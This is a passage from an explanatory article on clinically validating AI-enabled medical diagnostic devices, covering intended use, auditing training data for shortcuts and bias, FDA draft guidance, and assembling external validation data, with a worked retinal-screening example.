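# Validating AI-enabled medical diagnostic models: training data, validation data, precision and accuracy

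## The device, its intended use and the four aspects of validation

An AI-enabled diagnostic device is a medical product that uses a model to help detect, classify or predict disease in new patients. The model is a mathematical function that a computer has fitted to past cases. The software may run inside a scanner, on a hospital server or on a phone. Before selling a device in the United States or Europe, its maker generally has to supply evidence that it works for a stated purpose in a stated group of patients. Regulators call this work clinical validation, and in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges the result.

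The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised. The list had 1,614 entries when it was updated on 4 September 2026, according to *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Of these authorisations, 42 date from before 2016 and 335 from 2025. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology. The FDA compiles the list by searching public documents about each device for AI terms, so a product whose summary never mentions AI can be missing, and the true total is probably somewhat higher.

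### A stated use

The example here is an invented device that reads photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It has the three parts that *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (Chen, Lu and Simonetti, 2023) describes as typical of diagnostic models. First, a quality check may label the photograph ungradable. A model then gives each gradable photograph a score from 0 to 1. Finally, a fixed rule outputs "refer" for scores of 0.50 and above, meaning that the patient should see an eye specialist, and "no referral" for scores below 0.50. One screened patient in ten has disease that needs referral.

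Suppose that training is over and the developers' own figures look good. Whether the device works is still an open question, because nobody has yet said what it should do, for whom, or in whose hands. The maker settles this in the intended use, its statement of what the device does, for which patients, who operates it and in what setting. For the retinal device the statement might run as follows:

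> The software analyses colour photographs of the retina from adults with diabetes who attend a primary care clinic for routine eye screening. It advises, without review by a clinician, whether the patient needs referral to an eye specialist. Trained clinic staff take the photographs with camera model X.

Almost every phrase in the intended use statement commits the maker to something. "Without review by a clinician" means the device is autonomous, so the main evidence has to be its performance on its own. If an eye specialist saw the score and then decided, the maker would have to show that specialists do better with the device than without it. That requires a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device on the same cases. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA's draft guidance for makers, describes a continuum from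 autonomous systems to aids and notes that some devices need both kinds of evidence.

"Routine eye screening" matters just as much. Most people who come for screening are healthy, and a patient whose disease the device misses goes home without treatment. A device for confirming disease is used on patients whom a doctor already suspects of having it, and a false alarm may lead straight to treatment. Chen and colleagues make the same distinction between a rule-out test, for a disease that doctors must not miss and can treat safely, and a rule-in test, for a disease that needs confirming because its treatment does harm. A model that is adequate for one of these uses could be unfit for the other.

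The patients and equipment named in the intended use statement determine which data count as evidence. Photographs from a hospital eye clinic would show more advanced disease than a primary care clinic sees, and advanced disease is usually easier to spot. Photographs from another camera may differ in colour and sharpness, which is one reason the FDA asks makers to list compatible input devices and accepted ways of acquiring the data. Makers have a commercial reason to write a broad statement, but each extra camera or patient group needs its own evidence, which is a practical reason to keep the statement narrow.

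### The data sets

The model is a function *f*, learned from the training data, that takes an input *X* (here the photograph) and predicts a target *Y* (here whether the patient has disease that needs referral). Developers use another set of cases, the tuning data, to choose settings and compare versions. The maker judges the finished model on the validation data, also called test data, which are independent cases it keeps from the developers. To score any of these predictions, the maker needs a reference standard, often called ground truth, which is the best available way of establishing whether a patient has the condition.

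Developers usually estimate performance without any new cases. In cross-validation, they hold back one part of their data, train on the rest, score the part they held back, and repeat until every part has been held back once. This is internal validation, and Chen and colleagues treat it as only a starting point because the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose the retinal team trains forty versions and keeps the one that scores best on the tuning data. Some of its lead is real, but some is luck with those particular photographs and will not carry over to new patients. The cases also come from the clinics that supplied the training data, so the estimate is a poor guide to performance at a clinic with different patients and practices.

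External validation addresses both problems by testing the model on patients from sites or periods not used in development. Before anyone opens the validation data, the maker freezes one version, called the locked model, and tests only that version. Data leakage occurs if information from the validation data reaches the model or its developers before then. This can happen by accident, for example when one photograph of a patient is in the development data and another is in the validation data. Leakage makes the test easier than real use will be.

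### Four measures from one table

Suppose the maker runs the locked retinal device on 1,000 patients with gradable photographs. According to the reference standard, 100 of them have disease that needs referral.

| Device output | Disease needing referral | No such disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Refer" | A = 90 | D = 135 | 225 |
| "No referral" | B = 10 | E = 765 | 775 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

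The columns give sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the device refers, which is A/(A+B) = 90/100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the device does not refer, which is E/(D+E) = 765/900, or 85%.

A clinician interpreting a patient's result needs values calculated from the table's rows instead. The positive predictive value is the share of referred patients who have the disease, A/(A+D) = 90/225, or 40%. The negative predictive value is the share of patients with a "no referral" result who don't have the disease, E/(B+E) = 765/775, or 98.7%.

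So three out of five referred patients did not need the referral, although the device classified 855 of the 1,000 patients correctly. Patients without the disease outnumber those with it nine to one, so the false positives (15% of 900, or 135) outnumber the true positives (90% of 100, or 90). In a clinic with a different share of diseased patients, both predictive values would change even if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

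The letters C and F are absent because Chen and colleagues use them for a third row, for ungradable cases with and without disease. The row is needed because a device that classes difficult photographs as ungradable will seem to perform better, judged by the other four cells alone, than it does in the clinic.

### Two words with two meanings

Machine-learning engineers and regulators share much of their vocabulary, and with "validation" and "precision" this causes real confusion.

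To many engineers, validation is part of building the model. They check versions against a "validation set" and keep the best one, so a "validation accuracy of 94%" may be a score on the very cases that decided which version survived. Tuning data is the clearer name for such a set. Regulators mean proof of fitness for use. The FDA took its definition from a US device regulation, 21 CFR 820.3(z), under which validation is objective evidence that the requirements for a specific intended use "can be consistently fulfilled". The agency asks makers not to use the word for training or tuning in their submissions at all, and groups those activities under "development". (The regulation has since been overhauled: a 2024 rule set 2 February 2026 as the date on which the international quality standard ISO 13485 would replace most of that part of the code.)

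"Precision" is easier to confuse, because both of its meanings are numbers that describe performance. In machine learning it is another name for positive predictive value, so an engineer would say that the retinal device has a precision of 40%. Regulators and laboratory scientists use it to mean how closely repeated measurements of the same patient agree, which the table above does not show. If a nurse photographs one patient five times in ten minutes and the scores are 0.48, 0.53, 0.47, 0.55 and 0.51, the advice switches back and forth between "no referral" and "refer" although the eye has not changed. Counting true and false positives from single photographs would not reveal this inconsistency.

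### The four aspects

Feiming Chen, Hong Laura Lu and Arianna Simonetti are statisticians at the FDA's centre for medical devices. Their March 2023 paper surveys good statistical practice and reports no new experiments. They name four basic aspects of validating a diagnostic model: the quality of the training data, the quality of the validation data, the model's precision (in the regulators' sense) and its accuracy.

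By examining the training data, a maker can check whether the model learned from patients like those it will be used on, across the full range of disease severity, age, sex, race, ethnicity and geography. The maker can also find shortcuts, which are features that predict the diagnosis in the collected data but have nothing to do with the disease. In the paper's example, every image of a diseased case came from the same instrument, which is identified by a label in the picture. A model can score very well on such data by recognising the label.

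Whether the test would catch such a model depends on the validation data. If they come from the same clinics as the training data, they carry the same instrument label, and the faulty model passes. Chen and colleagues warn of test data that resemble the training data "too well", which happens when a maker splits one database at random.

Precision is whether the same patient would get the same result again. The maker can measure it early and fairly cheaply, because a precision study compares the device only with itself and so needs no reference standard. Accuracy is how well the output matches the reference standard. It is the main result and is more expensive to measure. The maker tests it in a pivotal study, usually with 95% confidence intervals, and may have to show that the confidence limit is better than a performance goal set in advance.

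Information about the training data is useful to a reviewer even when a model has passed a sound external test. The test would be enough on its own if it had unlimited cases, but real validation sets contain few patients with rare forms of a disease, sometimes none, and sensitivity can be 90% overall but much lower for those patients. A reviewer who knows that the training data also included few of them knows where to look for weak performance. Chen and colleagues add that a large neural network can memorise a small training set even when the labels are random, so they expect more evidence for an opaque deep learning model than for one whose workings people can follow.

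Besides the four aspects, the paper covers reader studies, the effect of the quality check and the handling of risk scores as additional considerations. For many devices, these matter as much as any of the four.

### From the paper to the FDA's draft guidance

The FDA reused much of this text in its draft guidance, issued on 7 January 2025. The agency organized the guidance by the parts of an application, such as risk assessment, data management and validation, rather than by the four aspects. But whole passages in Appendix C, on performance validation, match the paper almost sentence for sentence, and Section VIII, on data management, repeats some of the paper's wording on bias.

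| Subject | Chen and colleagues, 2023 | FDA draft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision study | Repeated measurements with the same operator and product, or with different ones | Nearly identical wording; adds that some devices need no such study, for instance where repeated use could harm the patient |
| Comparator (a clinician, another device or standard care) | "Often very useful" | "Always" part of the assessment |
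| Accuracy criterion | A confidence limit against a goal fixed in advance | The same; adds that a point estimate alone is generally not acceptable in the primary analysis |
| Measures for each type of output | Separate lists for yes/no results, risk groups, risk scores and continuous values | The same groups; adds two measures of average error for continuous values |
| Quality check | Two imaginary skin devices, one of which rejects more images and so appears more accurate; a table with an ungradable row | The same two devices without the table; adds an instruction to analyse the rejected cases |
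| Bias (Section VIII) | All diseased cases come from one instrument | The same example; adds a ruler that appears in photographs of melanoma |

If the validation data include several observations of each patient, the analysis has to account for their similarity, or the confidence intervals will be too narrow. This warning is in Appendix C but not in the paper.

The draft names no individual authors. It may be based on the paper, or both may draw on older material inside the agency. Either way, the paper is a good guide for manufacturers to what FDA statisticians look for, and the differences between the two texts show where the agency has since become stricter.

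Neither text is legally binding. The FDA states that its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, that "should" marks a recommendation, and that a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the statutes and regulations. The draft had still not been finalized by early December 2026. MedTech Dive reported that it was on the agency's B-list for fiscal 2026, which *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* defines as documents to publish as resources permit. It moved up on 1 October 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. The FDA is addressing devices that generate text or images separately, and that work is at an earlier stage, with a discussion paper issued in August (FDA, 2026).

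### Routes to market

A device reaches the US market by one of three main routes, depending partly on its intended use. Under 510(k), the most common route, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The predicate need not contain AI. De Novo classification is for a new kind of device of low to moderate risk that has no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, later makers can cite that device as a predicate. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk class and typically requires independent clinical evidence. According to IntuitionLabs, 96.7% of AI devices authorised up to 2023 went through 510(k), 2.9% through De Novo and 0.4% through premarket approval. The retinal device would probably take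 the 510(k) route, since the FDA has already authorised LumineticsCore, an autonomous system that also reads retinal photographs.

Authorisation by any route shows less about a device than many buyers assume. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a trial registry and the medical literature for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and 3 had a study of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The others may still have been tested, because a maker can validate a device on stored images without registering a trial. But outsiders can see little of the evidence, and most of what exists concerns whether the output was right rather than whether patients fared better.

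In the European Union, the retinal device would fall under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, while software that analyses specimens from the body, such as blood or tissue, falls under the companion regulation on in vitro diagnostics. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence for most diagnostic software before it is sold. For AI devices that need this assessment, the AI Act of 2024 adds duties on data governance, documentation and human oversight. As passed, the Act applied these duties to devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a maker planning a European launch should check which date is in force.

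In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the United Kingdom's medicines and devices regulator jointly published ten guiding principles for good machine learning practice. These are not binding either, but they overlap heavily with the four aspects. They include using representative data and keeping training and test sets independent of each other. The seventh is to focus on the performance of the human and the AI as a team, which none of the four aspects measures by itself.

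## Checking the training data

The FDA judges a device mainly by how the finished model performs on new patients, but it also asks what data the model was trained on. In its draft guidance, the FDA explains that the model is part of the device's mechanism of action and that its behaviour depends heavily on the training data. Gaps in the training data also indicate likely errors, which validation data with the same gaps can hide.

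The FDA calls the resulting errors AI bias, a tendency to produce incorrect results in a systematic but sometimes unforeseeable way. It comes from limits in the training data or wrong assumptions in the learning process. A team can look for its sources in five steps, and the first four need only a spreadsheet with one row per photograph.

### Where the cases came from

To establish provenance, the team first records the clinic, the date, the camera and the reason for the patient's visit for each photograph. Dates matter because, while data accumulate, a clinic may buy new equipment or a new laboratory test may change who gets a diagnosis. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, call such changes data shifts and warn that a model trained on old data may not fit current practice. The original purpose of the data also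 matters. A clinical trial admits only patients who meet its criteria, so its patients differ from those in routine care, although its records of ethnicity may be more complete. Data from abroad may reflect different patients and a different standard of care.

In the second step, the team compares the training set with the patients the device is meant for. Suppose that the maker of the retinal device has widened its intended use to two cameras, A and B, which clinics use about equally. It has 2,000 training photographs, one per patient, half of them from patients with disease. An invented comparison might look like this:

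| Characteristic | Expected in use | Training set |
|---|---|---|
| Early disease, among patients who need referral | 70% | 35% |
| Aged 65 or over | 40% | 42% |
| Women | 48% | 47% |
| Black patients | 15% | 3% |
| Ethnicity not recorded | 2% | 30% |
| From a hospital eye clinic | 0% | 60% |
| From camera A | 50% | 50% |

Age, sex and camera match well. Early disease is scarce, probably because so many cases came from hospital eye clinics. The model may therefore miss the patients who benefit most from screening. Ethnicity is missing for 30% of the set, so the true share of Black patients could be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

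The share of diseased patients is also far from the one in ten expected at screening, but developers often choose a 50/50 mix on purpose. According to Chen and colleagues, a developer can correct the mismatch afterwards by rescaling the predicted probabilities. No such correction exists for a kind of patient missing from the training data.

The FDA's list of characteristics is longer and includes disease subtypes, other illnesses, height and weight. For devices that analyse signals such as a heart trace, it also includes whether the patient was walking or resting during the recording.

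### The label and the camera

The third step is to cross-tabulate the label (disease or no disease) with every variable that describes how the image was produced, including camera, clinic, department, operator, date and file format. The result for the two cameras is alarming.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Camera B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

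This can easily happen if a hospital with camera A supplied most of the diseased cases and a screening programme with camera B supplied most of the healthy ones. Comparing percentages in the second step did not reveal it because each camera took exactly half of the photographs.

A model that ignored the retina and referred every patient photographed with camera A would catch 900 of the 1,000 diseased patients and clear 900 of the 1,000 healthy ones, so its sensitivity and specificity would both be 90%. If the maker split these photographs at random into training and test sets, the test set would have roughly the same 9-to-1 pattern and the model would pass.

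At a clinic that has only camera A, the same model refers everyone, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero. Of 1,000 people screened, 100 have the disease and the other 900 get a referral they don't need. At a clinic that has only camera B, the model refers nobody and misses all 100.

A real model would probably use both the camera's signature and some genuine signs of disease, which makes the fault harder to see. The team can expose it by calculating performance separately for each camera, since recognising the camera can't improve the model's results when all the photographs come from the same one.

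The team can remove the association between camera and diagnosis by keeping only 100 photographs from each of the four combinations, but this discards 1,600 of the 2,000 photographs. Giving the rare combinations more weight keeps every photograph but makes the model depend heavily on 200 of them. It is better to photograph more healthy patients with camera A and more diseased patients with camera B.

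The cross-tabulation should also include patient characteristics. *RoentMod* (2025) notes that models can estimate age, sex and body size from a medical image, and that an enlarged heart is more common in older adults. A model could therefore score fairly well at detecting enlarged hearts by recognising age.

### Duplicates, gaps and subgroups

The fourth step is to look for duplicates and missing data. A patient who appears under two identifiers counts twice in training and can cause data leakage. Missing data do more damage when they are concentrated in certain groups of patients. Alderman and colleagues give the example of people in poverty who have incomplete records because they can't afford to travel to hospital appointments. A developer who deletes incomplete records removes these patients from the training set, even though the cleaned data look better than the original. The labels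 also need checking. *Erroneous data* (Kristiansen, Kristensen and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis in which 12% of the patients in a Danish diabetes registry did not have diabetes.

The fifth step requires a model. During cross-validation, the team breaks down the model's results by age, sex, ethnicity, severity, clinic and camera. Alderman and colleagues ask developers to name in advance the groups that might fare worse, then search for unexpected ones, and report the uncertainty each time.

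Performance in a subgroup is usually hard to judge because the estimate is uncertain. Suppose that 20 of the 60 patients recorded as Black have disease and the model detects 16 of them. The sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the model may be much worse for this group than for everyone else or just as good. It makes sense to collect more cases before the pivotal study, which will test performance in this group again with independent patients.

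### Experiments on shortcuts

The camera example is invented, but Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found much the same problem with hospitals instead of cameras. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept X-rays from an Indiana network for an external test. The three sources provided 158,323 images in total. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and only 1.2% of the NIH images.

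The performance measure was the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Ranking the patients by hospital, without looking at the X-rays, gave 0.861 on the pooled data.

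Zech and colleagues also tested this network on each hospital separately, and its AUC fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled AUC was higher because many of the pairs of patients it is based on consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A model can rank such a pair correctly by identifying the hospital, and another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from both.

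The difference in pneumonia rates may not have caused the inflated score, because the hospitals also differed in other ways, such as the age of their patients. To test this, the team built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals, from a rate of 5% at both to 9.9% at one and 0.1% at the other. When the rates differed about tenfold, the model performed better on the two hospitals' pooled data than it did when the rates were equal, but it did not improve on the Indiana data. With equal rates, it performed about as well on the Indiana data as on the pooled data.

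This is good evidence of cause, because the team changed little else. The size of the loss in Indiana is less certain, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The confidence interval for the AUC of 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. Networks trained at a single hospital did not do significantly worse on the Indiana images than on images from their own hospital.

In 2020, many teams were training models to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined such models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using techniques that show which parts of an image drive the output. The models relied on shortcuts, meaning confounding factors rather than signs of disease in the lungs, and they failed in new hospitals. Their developers had gathered the training data in a way that was close to ideal for producing shortcuts. DeGrave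 and colleagues also argue that a good result on external data does not prove that a model uses the right features, since a shortcut may work at the new hospital too. A maker therefore still needs to audit its training data even if it plans an external test.

### Pre-trained models

Those networks are old for this field. Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large network that someone else has pre-trained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to their own task. They might hope that a model trained on images from so many hospitals would ignore the differences between them.

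In pathology, the study of tissue under a microscope, AI models can pick up which medical centre an image came from as well as the disease it shows. A pathology foundation model turns each image of tissue into a list of numbers, so that images it treats as similar lie close together. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested whether cancer type or medical centre had more influence on which images were among each image's 50 nearest neighbours. Cancer type had more influence in only one of the ten models, Virchow2. According to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the centre could be predicted from the numbers with 93–99% accuracy for all but one of the models. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) explains that centres leave these traces through differences in staining, scanners,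 surgical technique and laboratory protocol.

Kömen and colleagues then compared 20 models on 99,392 images from 34 centres. Their robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, where 1 means full robustness, and models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). So more training data helps, but it had not made any of these models fully robust by July 2026. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for each image instead of an average. Technical differences outweighed biology for some images, even in models where biology usually dominated.

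None of this proves that a diagnostic device built on such a model would take a shortcut. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, points out that a network may contain information about the hospital without using it for the diagnosis. But the review also describes another experiment by Kömen and colleagues, who deliberately linked medical centre and diagnosis in the data and found that models with more access to technical cues made more errors. The risk for a device maker therefore depends on both the foundation model and the maker's own training set. If diagnosis and hospital go together in that training set, the device can use the hospital information already in the foundation model as a shortcut.

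### Remedies

Developers can try to remove the technical differences from the images or from the model's internal numbers. Kömen and colleagues tried both together by standardising the stain colours and correcting the numbers for each centre's influence, but performance still dropped from one centre to another.

Another approach is to change the training. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to keep the features of the disease separate from several shortcuts at once, by minimising the information that one set of features carries about the other. The paper reports that this reduced the effect of multiple shortcuts in tests on three collections of MRI scans and X-rays. Methods like this work best when developers know which shortcuts to look for, and the cross-tabulation is an easy way to find out.

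*RoentMod* tested models on artificially altered versions of real chest X-rays and concluded that leading models that detect several diseases at once may be using shortcuts. For example, if a developer adds an enlarged heart to an X-ray and the model's score for an unrelated disease goes up, the model has probably learned that the two conditions tend to occur together.

All these remedies carry a risk. According to the *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* review, forcing a model to ignore a variable can remove a shortcut, suppress a real clinical difference, or do both. Age, for example, is a shortcut for some diagnoses and a true risk factor for many.

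### Whether representative data are enough

The usual rule is that all AI algorithms have to learn from data that reflect the intended use population, as MedTech Dive put it in its report of a talk by Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre. *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* illustrates the reason with dermatology models, which often perform worse on dark skin because their developers trained them mostly on fair skin. The natural remedy would be to include more patients with dark skin in the training data.

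But the rule is not sufficient, as the FDA acknowledges in the draft. Even with representative training data, a model can learn features that are peculiar to the data set and unrelated to the disease. The agency sees a particular danger where patients from different groups attend different sites. If most patients of one ethnicity came from a hospital with many severe cases, the model may treat ethnicity, or something correlated with it, as a sign of disease, even if the overall percentages match those of the intended population exactly.

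A collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. Popular X-ray collections often contain images taken after this treatment (*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, 2025). A model trained on them can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then do worst on untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

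The rule can reasonably be defended on the grounds that such a collection is not representative, since the device is meant for patients who have not yet been treated. This defence makes the rule much more demanding, because the data must then match the intended use in the timing of the image and in how disease, equipment and site occur together, which few makers could show.

Training data can cause problems even when they perfectly match the patient population. If a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, a representative sample will contain an association between the machine and severe illness, and a model may rely on it until the hospital changes its routine. The label can also measure the wrong thing. Alderman and colleagues describe an algorithm that used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for patients' need for care. It underestimated how ill Black patients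 were because the health system had historically spent too little on them, and a more representative sample would have reproduced the error.

### What the FDA wants in writing

Since neither a good test result nor a representative sample settles the matter, reviewers need a record of how the maker gathered and used its data. The draft guidance contains a long list of requests, and these are the main ones for training data:

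| Subject | What the FDA asks the maker to provide |
|---|---|
| Collection | Names of the sites, dates, size of each data set, selection criteria, known limitations; for an existing database, why it is appropriate |
| Cleaning | Rules for excluding cases and for handling missing data |
| Division | How the maker split the development data into training and tuning sets, and what it did with each |
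| Patients and equipment | Distributions of the relevant characteristics, with an explanation for any that are unavailable |
| Synthetic data | How the maker generated the data and why they are fit for purpose |
| Data augmentation | The methods used |
| Pre-trained models | The data set behind the model and how the maker obtained the model |

Synthetic data are artificial cases, for example from a computer simulation, that resemble patient data without describing any real person. Developers may use them to fill gaps in the training data, but Alderman and colleagues warn that they can introduce bias of their own. A generator trained on photographs of 60 Black patients can produce thousands of new ones, but it has no information about forms of the disease that none of the 60 had.

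Data augmentation adds altered copies of real cases, such as rotated or brightened photographs, to the training set. Chen and colleagues describe it as a common way to make a model less sensitive to small changes in the image. But it does not add patients, so if 20,000 training images came from 2,000 people, the maker should report both numbers.

The request about pre-trained models may be the hardest to meet, because a maker that downloads a foundation model knows only what the model's developers published. The maker may be unable to rule out that the pre-training data included images it later uses for validation.

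### STANDING Together

A maker that buys or downloads a data set has a similar problem, since it can't audit what nobody recorded. The STANDING Together recommendations by Alderman and colleagues address this problem. Eighteen cover what people who compile health data sets should document, and eleven cover what developers and other users should check and report.

Much of the first part covers the audit steps above, but some items are easy to overlook. Compilers should state why they created the data set and what it should not be used for. They should say which groups are missing and why, what share of patients is recorded as "unknown" or "other", and whether patients reported their own ethnicity or someone else assigned it. They should also describe measurement errors that differ between groups. For instance, pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, so a data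 set can include many of these patients and still record their oxygen levels incorrectly.

Users should report any difference between the data set's purpose and the device's intended use, and whether they used characteristics such as ethnicity as an input, a proxy or a label. If they adjusted the model to even out its performance across groups, they should explain how. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about their validity.

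More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the recommendations. Of these, 194 voted in the first of three online rounds, and 71 remained by the third. Online voters could remove an item only if at least 75% of them opposed it, and they removed none. The selection happened at a two-day meeting, where 26 people removed three items and added one. The recommendations reflect broad agreement about good practice, but they are not evidence that models built on well-documented data perform better.

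The recommendations are voluntary, although a regulator or funder may choose to require them. They set no minimum number of patients for any group. Detailed records can make patients with rare characteristics identifiable, so Alderman and colleagues suggest publishing totals for each group instead. They suggest a descriptive summary when a company doesn't want to reveal its data. A maker that can't provide the documentation at all should say so and explain why.

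## Assembling validation data the model has not seen

An audit of the training data can suggest where a model is likely to fail, but the maker has to test the model on new cases to find out whether it does. The test proves little if the developers have already used the test cases or very similar ones.

### Why internal estimates are too high

When the retinal team keeps the best of its forty versions, part of that version's lead is luck. Suppose each version would classify 85% of new patients correctly, and the team scores them all on 400 tuning photographs. Chance alone would spread the scores with a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points, and the best of forty independent scores would be about 89% on average. The effect of luck is smaller in practice, because all the scores come from the same photographs and the versions tend to make the same mistakes. The team needs new cases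 to tell how much of the lead is luck.

Cross-validation exposes a large network that has merely memorised its training photographs, because the model that scores each photograph has not trained on it. But it doesn't correct for choices the team made after seeing the cross-validation results.

### Random splits

Developers often set aside a random fifth of the database before development starts and open it only at the end. If they leave it alone until then, they cannot choose a model because it happened to score well on the test data. But the test photographs still resemble the training photographs "too well", as Chen and colleagues put it, since they come from the same clinics, cameras, staff and months. They lack the uncontrolled variation found in practice. The same problem arises when all the data come from a single clinic or health system, even if no patient is in both sets. For example,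 a random split would not have revealed that the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues did worse in Indiana than at the hospitals that supplied its training data.

### Later periods and new sites

*Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) sorts test sets by their relation to the training data. Test sets made by random splitting or cross-validation are internal. External test sets differ from the training data in time, place or both. A maker can claim more for a model tested on data further removed from its own, but such data costs more to obtain.

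| Validation data | What a good result supports | Cost and weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Other patients from the same database | The device works on similar patients at the same clinics | Almost free; any shortcut in the training data is probably in the test data too |
| A later period at the same clinics | It also copes with recent changes, such as new staff or equipment | The maker has to wait; shortcuts tied to the clinic survive |
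| New clinics in the same health system | It does not depend on one clinic's habits | Contracts, data transfer and grading for every clinic; the clinics may share cameras and protocols |
| A new health system or region | It works under different medical practice and with a different population | The most expensive; records and diagnoses may follow other rules, so a poor result is hard to explain |

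Researchers disagree about whether data collected later at the same clinics count as external. Walston and colleagues note that they do under PROBAST and TRIPOD+AI, two sets of criteria for studies of prediction models, because the developers did not use those data. But a model that recognises a clinic's camera will pass such a test if the clinic still uses the same camera.

The FDA draft says test data should generally come from sites the maker did not use in development. A single site may be enough for a first look at the data but is generally not enough to represent the intended population. The draft gives at least three geographically diverse clinical sites or health systems in the United States as an example of what may be appropriate, and suggests mixing settings such as large academic hospitals and community hospitals.

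Testing a model at three sites can reveal a gross failure but can't show how common such failures are. Suppose the model's sensitivity is 92%, 90% and 74% at three clinics of equal size. The average of 85% doesn't match the result at any of them, and three results are too few to tell whether the model would perform as badly as it did at the third clinic in one clinic out of three or one out of thirty.

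Foreign data are acceptable within limits. The maker has to explain how the patients, the course of the disease and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can be more sensitive to quirks in the data and users can't see how the models work. The draft sets no percentage, but a maker can ask the agency for its view before collecting data.

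The draft also restricts what the maker may do to the data afterwards. The maker may clean training data, for example by deleting duplicate or incomplete records, but may process test data only as the device will process them in use. If a technician brightens the dark photographs by hand before the test, the result won't show how the device performs in clinics, where no technician will do this.

Published research seldom meets this standard. Marconi and Cabitza (2025), in *Show and tell*, searched Scopus for articles from 2010 to 2023 in nine leading medical informatics journals. They found 6,459 with "machine learning" or "deep learning" in the title, abstract or keywords, of which only 239 (3.7%) also contained "external validation", "externally" or "external dataset". They conclude from this that fewer than 4% of the studies tested a system on data from another setting.

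The figure is rough because the search matches words. It misses a study whose abstract uses the phrase "a second hospital" instead, and it includes an article that only recommends external validation. The total may also contain reviews and other papers with no model to validate. The share ranged from 0.9% in the *Journal of Medical Systems* to 21.8% in *Lancet Digital Health*. Of the 239 articles, 232 appeared in the last five years, so external validation, or at least use of the term, was becoming more common.

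### Similar patients from separate sources

Chen and colleagues point out a tension between two requirements. The training and validation data should both represent the intended population, but they should overlap as little as possible in place and time. Two sets that represent the same population will also resemble each other, and the problem with a random split is that it makes them too similar.

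The maker can ease the tension by deciding which features the two sets should share. Both should have the ages, disease severity and cameras that the intended use implies, but differ in everything incidental, such as the particular clinics, staff and months of collection. If the retinal maker has agreements with twelve primary care clinics, it can assign eight to development and four to validation before collecting any photographs, ensuring that each group includes both cameras and both urban and rural clinics.

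This is much harder when sources are few. If only three hospitals treat a rare disease, holding one back for validation may remove a third of the training data. Chen and colleagues accept that some overlap is often unavoidable because of cost and feasibility. In that case, they suggest considering other ways to show that the model transfers, such as testing it on data from a later period.

The more the sets differ, the harder it is to explain a poor result. If sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% at the new clinics, the model may have relied on a shortcut, or the new patients may have earlier disease that is harder for anyone to see. An eye specialist can help show which by reading the same photographs. If the specialist's sensitivity also falls, the cases are probably harder. Marconi and Cabitza recommend judging external performance together with the similarity of the two data sets, so that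 a good score on very different patients counts for more than the same score on near-identical ones.

### Consecutive patients or an enriched set

The maker also has to decide which patients to take from each site, and the simplest rule is to take everyone. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*, suggest collecting all cases from a fixed period, such as a year, at the point in the workflow where the software would run. Their committee of developers, pathologists and researchers considers much of the advice valid for eye images too.

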